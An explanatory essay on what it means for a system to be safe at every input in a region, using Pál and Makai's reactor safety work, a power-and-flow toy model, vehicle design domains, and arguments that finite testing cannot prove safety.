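# Safe at every input in a region, not only at the nominal one: what the requirement means and what a finite number of runs can show

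## Safe at one input and safe at every input in a region

A system is safe over a region of inputs if every input in the region leads to an acceptable output. Engineers often check only the nominal case, in which each uncertain quantity has its expected value, and compare the resulting output with the permitted limits. A system can pass this check and still fail at nearby inputs, including some that are quite likely to occur.

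In *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, Pál and Makai (2002) distinguished safety at one input from safety at every input in a region, for nuclear reactors and other large plants. They wanted the output to be acceptable for every input that the uncertainty allows, and noted that analysts can check this only with a finite number of calculations. The question of what a finite number of calculations can establish also arises for neural networks and language models, which people also judge largely by trying them out.

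### A reactor simulation as a black box

Analysts test a nuclear power plant's emergency cooling by simulating accidents on a computer, not by breaking pipes in a working plant. The standard case is a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and water escapes faster than the plant can replace it, so an emergency system has to keep the fuel from overheating. The limits for this simulation are in Section 50.46 of the US federal rules on nuclear energy, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (eCFR, online text as of 17 July 2026). The calculated temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, must not exceed 2200 °F (about 1204 °C), and calculated oxidation must not exceed 0.17 of the cladding's thickness at any point. The section also limits the calculated amount of hydrogen released when the metal reacts with water.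 The date of the text matters a little because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, September 2026).

Bounds of this kind are called acceptance limits, and an output outside them is a violation. An input is the full set of values that can vary and go into the model on one occasion, such as the reactor's power when the pipe breaks, the size of the break, and how well the fuel conducts heat. A run is one execution of the system, or of a computer model of it, at one input.

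Pál and Makai reduce all this to a single line,

y = C(x),

where x is a list of input values (x₁, …, x_h), y is a list of output values (y₁, …, y_n), and C stands for the computer code that turns one into the other. The two lists need not have the same length. C is nonlinear, and in practical cases so complicated that they see no reason to expect a formula for it. It is also deterministic: the same input gives the same output in each run, up to the accuracy of the computation. When outputs differ between runs, they differ because the inputs did. A model treated in this way is a black box, meaning that the analyst uses nothing about it except the outputs of its runs.

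How much a run at one input shows about nearby inputs depends on the system. If outputs change gradually as inputs change, the run gives some information about the outputs at nearby inputs. Makai and Pál (2006), in *Best estimate method and safety analysis II*, applied the same input–output view to calculations with ATHLET, a code for the flow of heat and water in reactors, and found chaotic behaviour in part of the time interval they studied. Where a code behaves chaotically, two nearly identical inputs can lead to very different outputs.

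Every later claim about "all inputs" depends on which quantities count as inputs. Pál and Makai call a quantity an input if the analyst knows its possible values and the probability of each. They call it latent if the analyst fixes its value for the time being and ignores its uncertainty. They leave the grouping of constants to engineering judgement. If the analyst fixes a physical constant at a slightly wrong value, the constant never varies in the analysis, so a finding that the system is safe for every input does not cover the error.

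### The two definitions

In one example, Pál and Makai ran ATHLET three times on a simple experimental set-up with randomly varied inputs, plotted one output against time, and got three different curves. Pál and Makai concluded that the ordinary criterion of safe operation had to change, because one successful run does not guarantee that the next will succeed.

Write V for the set of acceptable outputs: y belongs to V when each y_j lies between its lower limit L_j and its upper limit U_j. (They call V the safety envelope.) Write x₀ for the nominal input, at which every uncertain quantity takes its expected value, and X for the input region, the set of all inputs for which the system has to be safe. The usual definition then reads

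safe at the nominal input: C(x₀) ∈ V, where x₀ = E[x],

with E[x] for the expected value of x. What Pál and Makai call their "more stringent definition" reads

safe over the region: for every x ∈ X, C(x) ∈ V.

The usual definition concerns a single input, so one run settles it. The stringent definition requires safety at every input in the region X, so the system is not safe over the region if C(x) is outside V for at least one x in X. Such an x is a counterexample. Where the output changes during the accident, the condition must also hold at every moment. A limit on the peak temperature is convenient because it covers all the moments at once.

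The paper's wording is a little loose here. It calls a state x safe if the output is acceptable for every x in X, using the same letter for the state being judged and for the inputs that range over the region. Read literally, this makes safety a property of the region rather than of a single state. The paper later treats it that way, counting an entire range as unsafe if it contains both safe and unsafe states.

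Safety over the region X implies safety at the nominal input x₀ whenever x₀ lies in X. It usually does, but a nominal input chosen as an expected value need not be a possible value. A valve that is either open or shut, with equal probability, has an expected position of half open, so a run at that input describes a plant that never exists. Safety at x₀ does not imply safety over X, which is why Pál and Makai (2013) complained in *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis* that some users of large codes are still content with the nominal output from the nominal input, when a judgement of safety ought to consider all possible inputs.

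They attached three remarks to the stringent definition.

1. The region may be infinite. A normally distributed input, for example, has no largest possible value. In practical calculations analysts confine such a variable to a finite interval by engineering judgement, and how they choose the interval turns out to matter a good deal.
2. Analysts check the claim by a given, finite number of runs with inputs from X. If one of them produces a value outside the limits, the verdict is unsafe, whatever happens at the nominal input.
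3. Even if every calculated output is acceptable, there is a probability that the state is actually unsafe.

The last two remarks imply that one bad run refutes the claim, while any number of clean runs leaves it open. Why no finite number of clean runs can prove the claim for a black box needs a separate argument. C is deterministic and X is fixed, so whether X contains a violating input is not a matter of chance. The "probability" in the third remark comes from the choice of runs, which may miss the violating inputs, or from the analyst's degree of belief after seeing the results. Pál and Makai blur this distinction towards the end of the paper, where they write that safety is random and not deterministic, although on their own definition only the evidence is random.

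### An example with power and flow

A toy model makes the gap between the definitions easy to compute. Suppose that the temperature rise of a coolant equals the power of the heater divided by the flow of the coolant, in units chosen so that no constants appear:

T = P / F.

The rise may not exceed 12. The nominal power is 100 and the nominal flow is 10, so the nominal rise is 100/10 = 10. This is below the limit, so the system is safe at the nominal input.

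Now let the power lie anywhere from 90 to 110 and the flow anywhere from 8 to 12. The rise increases with power and decreases with flow, so it is largest at the highest power and lowest flow, where it equals 110/8 = 13.75. This single violation is enough to show that the system is not safe over the region.

About 10.2% of the region violates the limit. A violation occurs when P/F > 12, or equivalently P > 12F. At the lowest flow, 8, every power above 96 and up to the maximum of 110 breaks the limit. This threshold rises with flow and reaches 110 at a flow of 110/12, about 9.17. The violating inputs therefore fill a right triangle with perpendicular sides of 14 and about 1.17 and an area of about 8.17. The whole region is a rectangle with sides 20 and 4 and an area of 80, so the violating share is 8.17/80.

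Suppose instead that better instruments and pumps hold the power between 95 and 105 and the flow between 9 and 11. The highest rise in the region is now 105/9, about 11.67. This is below 12, so the system is safe at every input in the region.

| Power | Flow | Rise at the nominal input | Highest rise | Share of region in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 110 | 8 to 12 | 10 | 13.75 | 10.2% |
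| 95 to 105 | 9 to 11 | 10 | 11.67 | 0% |

The nominal check gives identical results in both rows because it doesn't use the ranges. Finding the worst cases took one line of arithmetic only because the formula for T was known, and it showed which corner to check. With a black box in place of the formula, an analyst would have only a list of inputs tried and outputs obtained, and would have to decide how much that list shows about the inputs not tried.

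### Probability over the region

The 10.2% is a fraction of the rectangle's area. To interpret it as a probability, we need a distribution, which specifies how likely the different inputs are. Under a uniform distribution, equal areas of the rectangle are equally likely, so the probability that an input drawn from it produces a violation, called the unsafe share, is also 10.2%.

A different distribution over the same rectangle gives a different unsafe share. Suppose the plant runs at a uniformly random point in the narrow region nine times in ten, and in the wide region one time in ten. The expected power and flow are still 100 and 10, and the worst case is still 13.75, but the unsafe share drops to about 1% because violations now occur only when the plant runs in the wide region. The verdict under the stringent definition doesn't change, since that definition doesn't involve probabilities.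 Pál and Makai's 2013 paper describes a similar imaginary device with 2,500 possible states, 25 of which break a limit. Its unsafe share is 1% if all states are equally likely, but the device is still not safe over its region.

A region can have an unsafe share of zero and still contain an unsafe input. If the rule in the example required the rise to stay strictly below 13.75, only one input in the wide rectangle would break it, the corner with power 110 and flow 8. The unsafe share would be zero, because a uniform distribution gives any single point probability zero.

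Section 50.46 combines a search for the worst case with a requirement about probability. Analysts must calculate enough accidents of different sizes and locations to give assurance that the most severe are among them. For uncertainty in the method and its inputs, the rule requires "a high level of probability" of staying within the criteria, which is stricter than checking only the nominal input but less strict than requiring every input to meet them.

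When inputs vary at random, the outputs have a distribution. Its 0.95-quantile is the value that 95% of outputs do not exceed. For the wide region with uniform inputs, the 0.95-quantile of the rise is exactly 12.5. This is above the limit of 12, so fewer than 95% of the outputs are acceptable. The coverage of a bound, which Pál and Makai write as γ, is the share of the output distribution at or below that bound.

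An analyst who has only runs must estimate the distribution of the outputs from a sample. The calculations that follow assume that each run draws its input from the stated distribution independently of the other runs. The outputs of a single run may still depend on one another; for example, a hotter cladding also oxidises faster. In the wide region, a single run is clean with probability 0.898, so ten independent runs are all clean with probability 0.898¹⁰, or about 0.34. Roughly one analyst in three who made ten such runs would see no violation, although about a tenth of the region is bad. Ten runs bunched around the nominal input would almost always be clean, but they would not be independent draws from the region.

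The confidence of a sampling procedure, written β, is the probability that its result meets the stated guarantee. Suppose the procedure takes the highest output of ten runs as an upper bound, and the bound must have a coverage of more than 95%. In the example, the bound meets this requirement when at least one of the ten outputs is above 12.5. The probability that all ten are at or below 12.5 is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. The procedure therefore has a confidence of about 40% for a coverage of 95%, and making more runs would raise that confidence.

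The 40% describes the procedure over many repetitions. It is not the chance that the system is safe, or the chance that one particular bound is good. For this system, whenever all ten runs are clean, the highest output is at most 12, which is below 12.5, so the bound is always too low in that case. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, had seen enough misreadings in engineering practice to explain again that β is the probability that the largest of the N outputs exceeds the γ-quantile of the unknown distribution. They also note that even when every output in a sample is acceptable, there is a non-zero probability that later outputs should be rejected.

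## Choosing the region, and shortcuts that avoid checking it

In the power-and-flow example, narrowing the ranges changed the verdict from unsafe to safe, although the formula, the limit and the nominal input stayed the same. A claim of safety over a region is therefore useful only if the region is well chosen. Choosing it means deciding which quantities vary, how far, and in which combinations.

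### Which quantities vary, and how far

Analysts rarely vary every input. They hold some quantities fixed, which Pál and Makai call latent data. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, describes a practice in which analysts vary the inputs that contribute most to the uncertainty of the output. They should then show that leaving out the rest does not understate this uncertainty by much. A claim that every input in the region is safe needs stronger support, because a fixed quantity could matter at a single point. In the narrow region of the example, the highest rise is 11.67, at one corner, and the limit is 12. A fixed quantity that could add 0.34 there would make the claim false, however little it matters elsewhere.

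Ranges come from measurements, manufacturing tolerances, control settings or expert opinion. Suppose the heater's power is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 5, and the flow is independently normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. The analyst has to cut both distributions somewhere. Cutting them at one standard deviation from the mean gives the narrow region of the earlier example, and cutting them at two gives the wide one.

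| Cut, in standard deviations | Power | Flow | Highest rise | Safe over the region, with a limit of 12? | Probability of an input outside the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 to 105 | 9 to 11 | 11.67 | yes | 53% |
| 2 | 90 to 110 | 8 to 12 | 13.75 | no | 8.9% |
| 3 | 85 to 115 | 7 to 13 | 16.43 | no | 0.5% |

The verdict changes at about 1.18 standard deviations. The "yes" in the first row is correct, but it covers fewer than half of the states the plant will be in. An analyst who reports such a verdict should report the last column with it.

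A cut is easier to defend where something enforces it. A nuclear plant's technical specifications limit some operating quantities. Mendizábal Sanz wants the calculation to include the permitted limits of these quantities, because the analysis has to show that the operation allowed by the specifications is safe. That operation may go well beyond how the plant usually runs.

Ranges alone do not determine the region, because some combinations of values may be impossible. Suppose a controller raises the flow steadily from 8 to 12 as the power goes from 90 to 110. The region is then a line across the rectangle, and the system is safe everywhere on it because the highest rise is 90/8 = 11.25. If the flow instead falls from 12 to 8 as the power rises, the line ends in the bad corner, and the highest rise is 110/8 = 13.75.

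An analyst who ignores such dependence and checks the whole rectangle errs on the side of caution, because the rectangle contains both lines. But a probability calculated by ignoring the dependence can be wrong in either direction. With power spread evenly over its range, the unsafe share is 0 when flow rises with power and 20.6% when flow falls as power rises. Treating power and flow as independent gives 10.2%, which is too high for the first plant and too low for the second.

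### A declared region: the automated vehicle

Manufacturers of automated vehicles must declare a region to get approval. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines this region, the operational design domain, as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". The regulation is in force, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March 2026. Under the 2022 text, the manufacturer sets the boundaries, and the vehicle must recognise conditions such as rain, snow, fog, time of day, light, lane markings and type of road, and bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches a boundary.

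A manufacturer can make the safety claim easier to support by shrinking the domain, for example by excluding snow, but the vehicle will then stop more often. It must also still respond correctly outside the domain. A car designed for clear weather has to recognise fog while driving in it. The full region for the safety claim therefore includes conditions beyond the design domain, where the only acceptable output is a safe stop. BSI (2023), the British standards body, uses a separate term, target operational domain, for the real conditions a vehicle may meet where it is deployed, and notes that some may lie outside the design domain. ISO's *Road Vehicles*, an international standard for specifying these domains, sets no limit on the domain for vehicles at level 5, the highest level of automation.

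A list of weather and road types also falls far short of specifying a set X of inputs, because it doesn't enumerate what other road users may do. The EU text covers their behavior with a requirement to handle "reasonably foreseeable" critical scenarios. It also requires the vehicle to be free of unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This standard doesn't require an acceptable output at every input, so a vehicle could meet it and still crash in some situations inside its domain.

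Global rules approved by a UN forum in June 2026 likewise require manufacturers to demonstrate the absence of unreasonable risk, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A draft UN Regulation on approving automated driving systems, No. 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to a United Nations notification (2026). *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells testing software for such vehicles, quotes the regulation as requiring "reasonable coverage of the ODD [operational design domain] and its boundaries". Coverage here means how fully the test scenarios represent the driving conditions, not the share γ of an output distribution. The region is even harder to write down for an image classifier or a language model that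 accepts any text.

### Adding a distribution

Claiming that every input in a region is safe requires specifying only the region. Any statement about a quantile or the share of inputs that are unsafe also requires a probability distribution over the inputs, and often the analyst knows only their range.

A range means only that the value lies inside it. Treating the range as a uniform distribution adds the assumption that all the values inside are equally likely, and Mendizábal Sanz insists that the two are completely different models. Experts disagree about whether to add this assumption. Some would not use probability at all when information is scarce. Others assign the uniform distribution on the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing the distribution that adds the least to what is known.

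The assumption that counts as the weakest can depend on how an engineer expresses the quantity. If the flow is uniform between 8 and 12, the probability that it is below 10 is 50%. The engineer could equally record the reciprocal, the time one unit of coolant takes to pass. If that time is uniform over the same range of conditions, the probability that the flow is below 10 is 60%.

Bai, Tempo and Fu, in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, looked for a better justification. They study control systems whose uncertain parameters lie in a box. They point out that if a system has both good and bad inputs, a distribution that puts no weight on the bad ones makes the unsafe share 0, and one that puts all its weight on them makes it 1. They conclude that the number is "meaningless" without a reason for choosing the distribution.

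Bai and colleagues report a result by Barmish and Lagoa that gives one reason for choosing the uniform distribution. The result assumes that the inputs are independent, and that the density of each is symmetric about the middle of its range and never rises towards the edges. (Bai and colleagues print "nondecreasing", which must be a slip, because a density rising towards the edges would make extreme inputs more likely than the uniform one does.) It also assumes that the set of acceptable inputs is symmetric about the centre and convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Of all the input distributions that meet these conditions, the uniform one gives the acceptable set the lowest probability. An analyst who trusts the conditions but doesn't know the exact distribution can therefore use the uniform one to get an upper bound on the unsafe share.

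The power-and-flow example needs a small adjustment to fit, because violations occur in only one corner and its acceptable set is therefore not symmetric. If we also exclude the reflection of the bad triangle through the centre, the remaining set is a symmetric, convex strip. Exactly half of the probability outside the strip lies in the original triangle, where the real violations are. So 10.2% is the highest unsafe share that any distribution of this kind can give on the wide region.

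The bound fails when the bad inputs lie in a band near the middle. For example, if one input ranges from −1 to 1 and violations occur between 0.1 and 0.2, the unsafe share is 5% under the uniform distribution but 8.5% under a triangular one that peaks at 0. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that good and bad sets generally lack the required shape.

Their own two theorems don't require the condition on shape, but justify less. One shows that the uniform distribution is optimal if the analyst measures the size of the bad set by ordinary volume. As they point out, if the analyst measures size by another distribution, that distribution is optimal instead. The result therefore doesn't help the analyst choose between flow and its reciprocal.

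The other theorem is about finding the worst output. It assumes a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound L on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Bai and colleagues conclude that uniform sampling brings the highest sampled output close to the true maximum in no more runs than sampling from any other density in the class they consider. A non-uniform density must be thin somewhere, and the maximum may be there. This supports searching evenly when one doesn't know where the bad inputs are, but it doesn't show that inputs occur evenly. The proof also has a gap at the edges of the region. It uses the same volume for the neighbourhood of every possible maximum, but at the corner of a rectangle only a quarter of that neighbourhood lies inside, and the worst case for power and flow is at a corner.

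Even where the uniform distribution is the right one, the probabilistic claim can hold while the every-input claim fails. Bai and colleagues let four parameters of a control system range from −0.5 to 0.5, drew 4,603 inputs uniformly and found the system stable at all of them. That gave 99% confidence that the bad inputs fill at most a thousandth of the box. But the formula shows that the system is not stable at any input whose first parameter equals 0.01. These inputs form a slice of zero volume that passes very close to the nominal input at 0. Bai and colleagues knew about the slice, and offered this box, which has 6.25 million times the volume of the one they started from, for applications in which a small risk may be justified.

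### The model and the real system

All these claims concern the calculated output. Mendizábal Sanz writes the true output as the model's output plus a discrepancy, which in the notation used here is

y_true = C(x) + D(x),

where D(x) is the amount by which the model is wrong at input x. An analyst can treat part of a model's imperfection as input uncertainty by letting its adjustable constants vary. D is the error that remains, for example because the equations leave out a physical process.

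More runs of the model give no information about D. The real system is safe over the narrow region if the model nowhere underestimates the rise by more than 0.33, the gap between the highest calculated rise and the limit. Support for that has to come from experiments, which are also finite in number, and engineers cannot carry out severe-accident experiments on a working plant. So the problem of inferring something about every input from a few comes up again for D. Pál and Makai do not address this problem, and say that they deal only with the uncertainty of the code, which is one part of the total.

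Some errors are hard to describe with a distribution. For example, analysts simulate a plant by dividing it into cells, and they do not know exactly how much error the division introduces. According to Mendizábal Sanz, they commonly choose a division that makes the results moderately pessimistic.

### Assuming the worst of every input

It was once usual to make the entire calculation deliberately pessimistic. In a conservative analysis, the analyst gives each influential input an unfavourable value and compares the output with the limit, often after a single run. In a best-estimate analysis, the analyst uses the most realistic model available, assigns distributions to the inputs, makes many runs and requires a high quantile of the output to stay below the limit. Mendizábal Sanz describes the move from conservative to best-estimate analysis as replacing a quantile of very high but unknown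 order with one of high and specified order.

The conservative run relies on the analyst knowing which direction is worse for each input. For power and flow this is easy, and one run with both at their worse limits gives the worst case. Pál and Makai doubt that the direction is so clear in a complicated process, and add that two approximations that are each conservative alone may not be conservative together.

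Safety equipment can make two faults together less severe than either one alone. Suppose a backup pump starts only when two sensors both give abnormal readings, to prevent false starts. The peak temperature is 10 in normal conditions, and the limit is 11. Each of two faults raises the peak by 1.5 and causes a different sensor to give an abnormal reading. The pump lowers the peak by 4 when it runs. Either fault alone gives 11.5, which violates the limit, but both together start the pump and give 10 + 3 − 4 = 9. An analyst who checks only the case with both faults, assuming it is the worst, gets a peak below the normal one and misses both violations.

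Mendizábal Sanz says that setting all inputs to their worst values often works well but may not produce the worst output in a strongly nonlinear code. He describes the real task as an optimisation, or "pessimization", that searches for the combination of inputs giving the most severe result. Analysts sometimes choose extreme values to compensate for this possible error, but that doesn't help in the pump example, where making both faults larger still starts the pump. The Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate conservatism in safety cases* also warns that pessimistic values can easily combine into a "ridiculously unrealistic" output without the analyst knowing. For example, five factors that are each 20% too high multiply to a result about 2.5 times too high.

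Many best-estimate analyses of pipe breaks include a conservative step. Analysts first hold the random inputs at their nominal or mean values and look for the break size and position that give the hottest cladding. They then keep that break and sample the random inputs. This works if the same break is worst whatever values the random inputs take. But suppose break A gives a peak of 10 + z and break B a peak of 9.5 + 3z, where z is uniform between −1 and 1. At z = 0 break A is worse, so the analyst keeps A and never sees a peak above 11. If the limit is 12, break B exceeds it for 8.3% of the values of z.

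If a single conservative run is safe, it shows that the whole region is safe when two conditions hold. Throughout the region, raising any one input must move the output in a known direction, whatever the values of the other inputs, and the run must set every input to the worst end of its range. Because the output is then monotonic in each input, no other point in the region can give a worse result.

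### Adding a margin to the nominal result

An engineer may instead run only the nominal input and require the result to be well below the limit. With a nominal rise of 10 and a limit of 12, the margin is 2. That is enough for the narrow region, where the rise is at most 1.67 above nominal, but not for the wide one, where it is up to 3.75 above. A margin is large enough if it is at least the greatest increase over the nominal output in the region plus the model's largest possible underestimate, but the nominal run doesn't measure either quantity.

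The analyst could estimate the increase from the slopes at the nominal input. An extra unit of power there adds 0.1 to the rise and a lost unit of flow adds 1, so ten more units of power and two fewer of flow should add 3, for a rise of 13. The actual rise is 13.75, because losing a unit of flow adds more when flow is already low and power is high. If the limit were 13.5, an analyst relying on this estimate would pass a system that exceeds the limit.

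A sound margin is based on a bound on how far the output can move from its nominal value anywhere in the region, such as a Lipschitz constant multiplied by the greatest distance from the nominal input. If a code behaves chaotically, as ATHLET did in part of Makai and Pál's calculations, any such bound may be too large to be useful.

### Varying one input at a time

Many analysts test inputs other than the nominal one, but change only one quantity at a time and keep the others at their nominal values. With a limit of 13, the power-and-flow system passes this check, because the highest power alone gives 110/10 = 11 and the lowest flow alone gives 100/8 = 12.5. The two together give 110/8 = 13.75, which exceeds the limit. Here the analyst could have caught the problem by adding the separate increases of 1 and 2.5 to the nominal 10, which gives 13.5.

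Adding up the increases fails when inputs matter only in combination. Let two inputs a and b range from −1 to 1, with nominal values of 0, and let the output be

y = 10 + 4ab.

Moving a or b alone leaves the output at exactly 10, but at a = b = 1 the output is 14. If the limit is 12, about 7.7% of the square violates it, and no number of one-at-a-time runs will find any of that area. The same runs would also mislead an analyst using them to choose which inputs to vary in the main analysis, because both inputs would appear to have no effect and the analyst would fix them at 0.

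Varying one input at a time is sound when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, and the inputs can vary independently. The worst output is then the nominal output plus the largest increase each input can cause. When these conditions aren't known to hold, one-at-a-time runs reach very little of the region. For ten inputs, the nominal run and two extreme runs per input make 21 runs. The smallest convex set that contains all 21 points fills about one part in 3.6 million (exactly 1/10!) of the box. Running every corner instead takes 1,024 runs for ten inputs and more than a billion for thirty, and a violation can still lie in the interior.

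## Why no finite set of runs can prove every input safe

No finite number of runs of a black box can prove that every input in a continuous region is safe, though making more runs and spreading them better helps. Pál and Makai noted this limitation without giving an argument for it. The argument has three premises.

1. The analyst's only evidence about the system is its outputs at N inputs.
2. The region contains at least one other input.
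3. For any record of N acceptable outputs, some system that the analyst cannot rule out gives the same N outputs and produces a violation at another input.

A record proves a claim only if the claim holds for every system that fits the record. By the third premise, at least one such system is unsafe at some input in the region, so the record doesn't prove that the system is safe over the whole region.

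### Building a system that passes every run

To prove the third premise, we can take a safe system and alter it where nobody looked. Suppose an analyst runs the power-and-flow example at the nominal input, with power 100 and flow 10, and at the four corners of the narrow region. The highest rise is 11.67, below the limit of 12. Now consider a different system,

T′ = P/F + 10 · max(0, 1 − d/0.5),

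where d is the distance from the point with power 100 and flow 10.5. At that point the added term is 10 and the rise is about 19.5, a clear violation. The nearest of the five runs is the nominal one, exactly 0.5 away, so the added term is zero there and at all four corners. The analyst would get the same five outputs from T′ as from P/F.

The same construction works for any finite number of runs. An untested point in a continuous region always has some positive distance r to the nearest tested one, so a bump of radius r around it fits in the gap. The alteration doesn't need a kink or a sudden edge. The product of the squared distances from x to each tested input, scaled to equal 1 at the chosen untested point, is a polynomial that is zero at every tested input. Adding a large enough multiple of it to a safe system creates a violation.

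A finite number of runs can't prove every input safe even if the analyst chooses each input based on earlier outputs. Suppose a second system behaves like the safe one except that it violates the requirement at an input the analyst doesn't try on the safe one. The analyst sees the same outputs from both systems, so makes the same choices and misses the violation. Choosing inputs at random can't prove safety either. Suppose an analyst divides the region into a million cells and makes 1,000 runs, choosing the inputs by any method. On the safe system, the runs touch at most 1,000 cells, so at least one cell has at most a 0.1% chance of being touched. A system that misbehaves only in that cell passes with a probability of at least 99.9%.

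The construction is even simpler for computer programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) uses a program that returns 0 within three steps on every input except one value m, on which it runs forever. For any finite list of tested inputs, one can choose an m that is not on it. A run can also stop too early to show a violation, which matters when safety requires acceptable outputs at every moment. Another program in the paper counts down from a number d and performs a forbidden operation at step 2d + 3. With d = 500,000, a test of a million steps ends just before the violation.

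Even ordinary calculations can fail at one input and succeed at its neighbours. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025), by Mikaitis, Giordano and Rizyal, gives an example that computes eˣ in a number format with eight binary digits by adding up terms of the usual series and rounding the sum towards zero. At x = 1.46875 the exact value is about 4.34380, so it should round to 4.34375, which the format can represent. If the series stops after the eighth-power term, the sum falls just below 4.34375 and rounds down to 4.3125 instead. At the next inputs on either side, 1.4609375 and 1.4765625, the same shortened sum rounds correctly.

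### The probability of missing a violation

Suppose the analyst draws N inputs independently from the input distribution, and the unsafe share is ε. Each run misses the violating set with probability 1 − ε, so the probability that all of them miss it is

(1 − ε)ᴺ.

For ε = 0.0001 and N = 59, a common sample size in reactor licensing, the probability that all 59 runs miss the unsafe inputs is 0.9999⁵⁹, or about 99.4%. Reducing that probability to 5% would take 29,956 runs.

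The miss probability falls with every additional run but never reaches zero, unless every input is unsafe. For a fixed ε, enough runs can make a miss arbitrarily unlikely. But for any fixed N, there are unsafe systems that are likely to pass. If ε = 0.01/N, all N runs miss with a probability of at least 99%. And if the violating set has probability zero, like the single bad corner in the earlier example, independent random runs miss it with probability 1, no matter how many there are.

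### No limit on how bad the unseen violation is

The bump in T′ had a height of 10, but the five outputs would have been the same if its height had been 10 million. The miss probability depends only on the unsafe share ε, so the runs are as likely to miss a catastrophic violation as a slight one with the same ε.

Clean runs do not bound the average harm either. Suppose a system causes a loss of 100 million in one case out of 10,000 and no loss otherwise. Its average loss is 10,000 per case, yet 59 independent runs will show an average loss of zero 99.4% of the time. A bound on ε would limit how often violations occur, but not the average loss. Sometimes the analyst does know the worst that can happen, for instance because a tank holds only so much fuel, but that knowledge comes from the size of the tank and not from clean runs.

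### Why one violation settles the question

One violation refutes a claim of safety over a region, but no finite number of clean runs proves it. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) describes this asymmetry in terms from logic. A Π₁ statement has the form "every n has a certain property", where a finite computation can check the property for any given n. A Σ₁ statement has the form "some n has the property". "The program is unsafe" is Σ₁, so finding one violation proves it. "The program is safe" is Π₁, so however many tests pass, an untested input may still cause a violation. The paper also proves that, whatever method proposes the inputs, any stopping rule that a computer can follow will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs.

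The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the best-known statement of the asymmetry in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where he wrote that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". He gave the remark as a corollary to an argument about a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. The circuit had to handle 2⁵⁴ different multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Sampling could reach only a negligible fraction of the cases and might leave whole classes of critical multiplications untested.

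Dijkstra also explained why every case should be right. The multiplier would perform only a tiny part of the multiplications it was capable of in its lifetime, but nobody knew which ones, so users had to require all of them to be correct. The same reasoning supports requiring safety over a region for a plant that will pass through only a few of its possible states. This argument is weaker when there is good information about which states are likely and a rare failure would do little damage.

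In his July 1970 essay *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, Dijkstra contrasted programmers with mathematicians, who accept that one counterexample disproves a conjecture. He complained that when a program fails, its author objects that it went wrong only in a very special case. That objection is relevant to a claim that failures are rare, but one special case is enough to disprove a claim that every input is safe.

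### If the analyst can look inside

The first premise is that outputs are the only evidence. Dijkstra rejected it. He concluded that one must use the structure of the mechanism, because nobody can convincingly demonstrate that a black box is correct. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* he described the aim as finding a few cases such that, if they work, "all others must work as well". Reasoning then covers the other cases, and in the best case no tests are needed.

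The two-sensor backup pump from the previous section is a small example, provided each fault has a fixed size. An analyst who can read the control logic sees that the pump's behaviour depends only on two yes-or-no conditions, so four runs cover every combination. Without access to the logic, an analyst would have no reason to single out the two one-fault violations from the many other possible behaviours.

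This conclusion depends on the description being right. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* notes that when a system has few enough paths to list, one can check them all, and the remaining risk is that the list doesn't match the deployed system. If an electrician has wired a third sensor to the pump and left it off the diagram, the four runs may miss a violation.

### If every input can be run

The second premise fails when the runs include every input in the region. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay on Dijkstra's remark, points out that you can prove a function with finitely many inputs correct by trying them all. It adds that tests prove the absence of bugs for the inputs tested. This is true if the system is deterministic and someone can tell whether each output is right.

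Exhaustive testing is practical only when the input is small enough. A 32-bit floating-point number, a common computer format for decimals, has 4,278,190,080 finite values. Mikaitis and colleagues, who measured errors in the mathematical functions of the Julia programming language, could therefore test every input of a function that takes one such number and report its true worst error. The source code of the Rust programming language includes a test that tries every 32-bit pattern, which a comment says takes about an hour. At that speed, testing every value of a much larger input would take too long to be practical.

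| Inputs | Number of cases | Time at the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit number | 4.3 billion | about an hour |
| Two 32-bit numbers, or one 64-bit number | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 490,000 years |
| Two 64-bit numbers | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 9 × 10²⁴ years |

Even a machine that checked a billion billion cases per second would need about 11 trillion years, several hundred times the age of the universe, to check every case in the last row. For 64-bit functions, Mikaitis and colleagues report only lower bounds on the worst error, because an untested input may give a larger error than any they tested.

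Whether testing every input is practical depends on how long each run takes and how many can run at once. At a billion multiplications per second, Dijkstra's 2⁵⁴ cases would take 208 days, and a thousand processors could finish them in about five hours. The narrow power-and-flow region contains about 2.7 trillion pairs of 32-bit numbers, which would take under 27 days at the speed of the Rust test. But if each run were an hour-long reactor simulation, testing the same pairs would take over 300 million years. It would also cover only the values the program can represent, whereas the power and flow in a real plant can fall between them.

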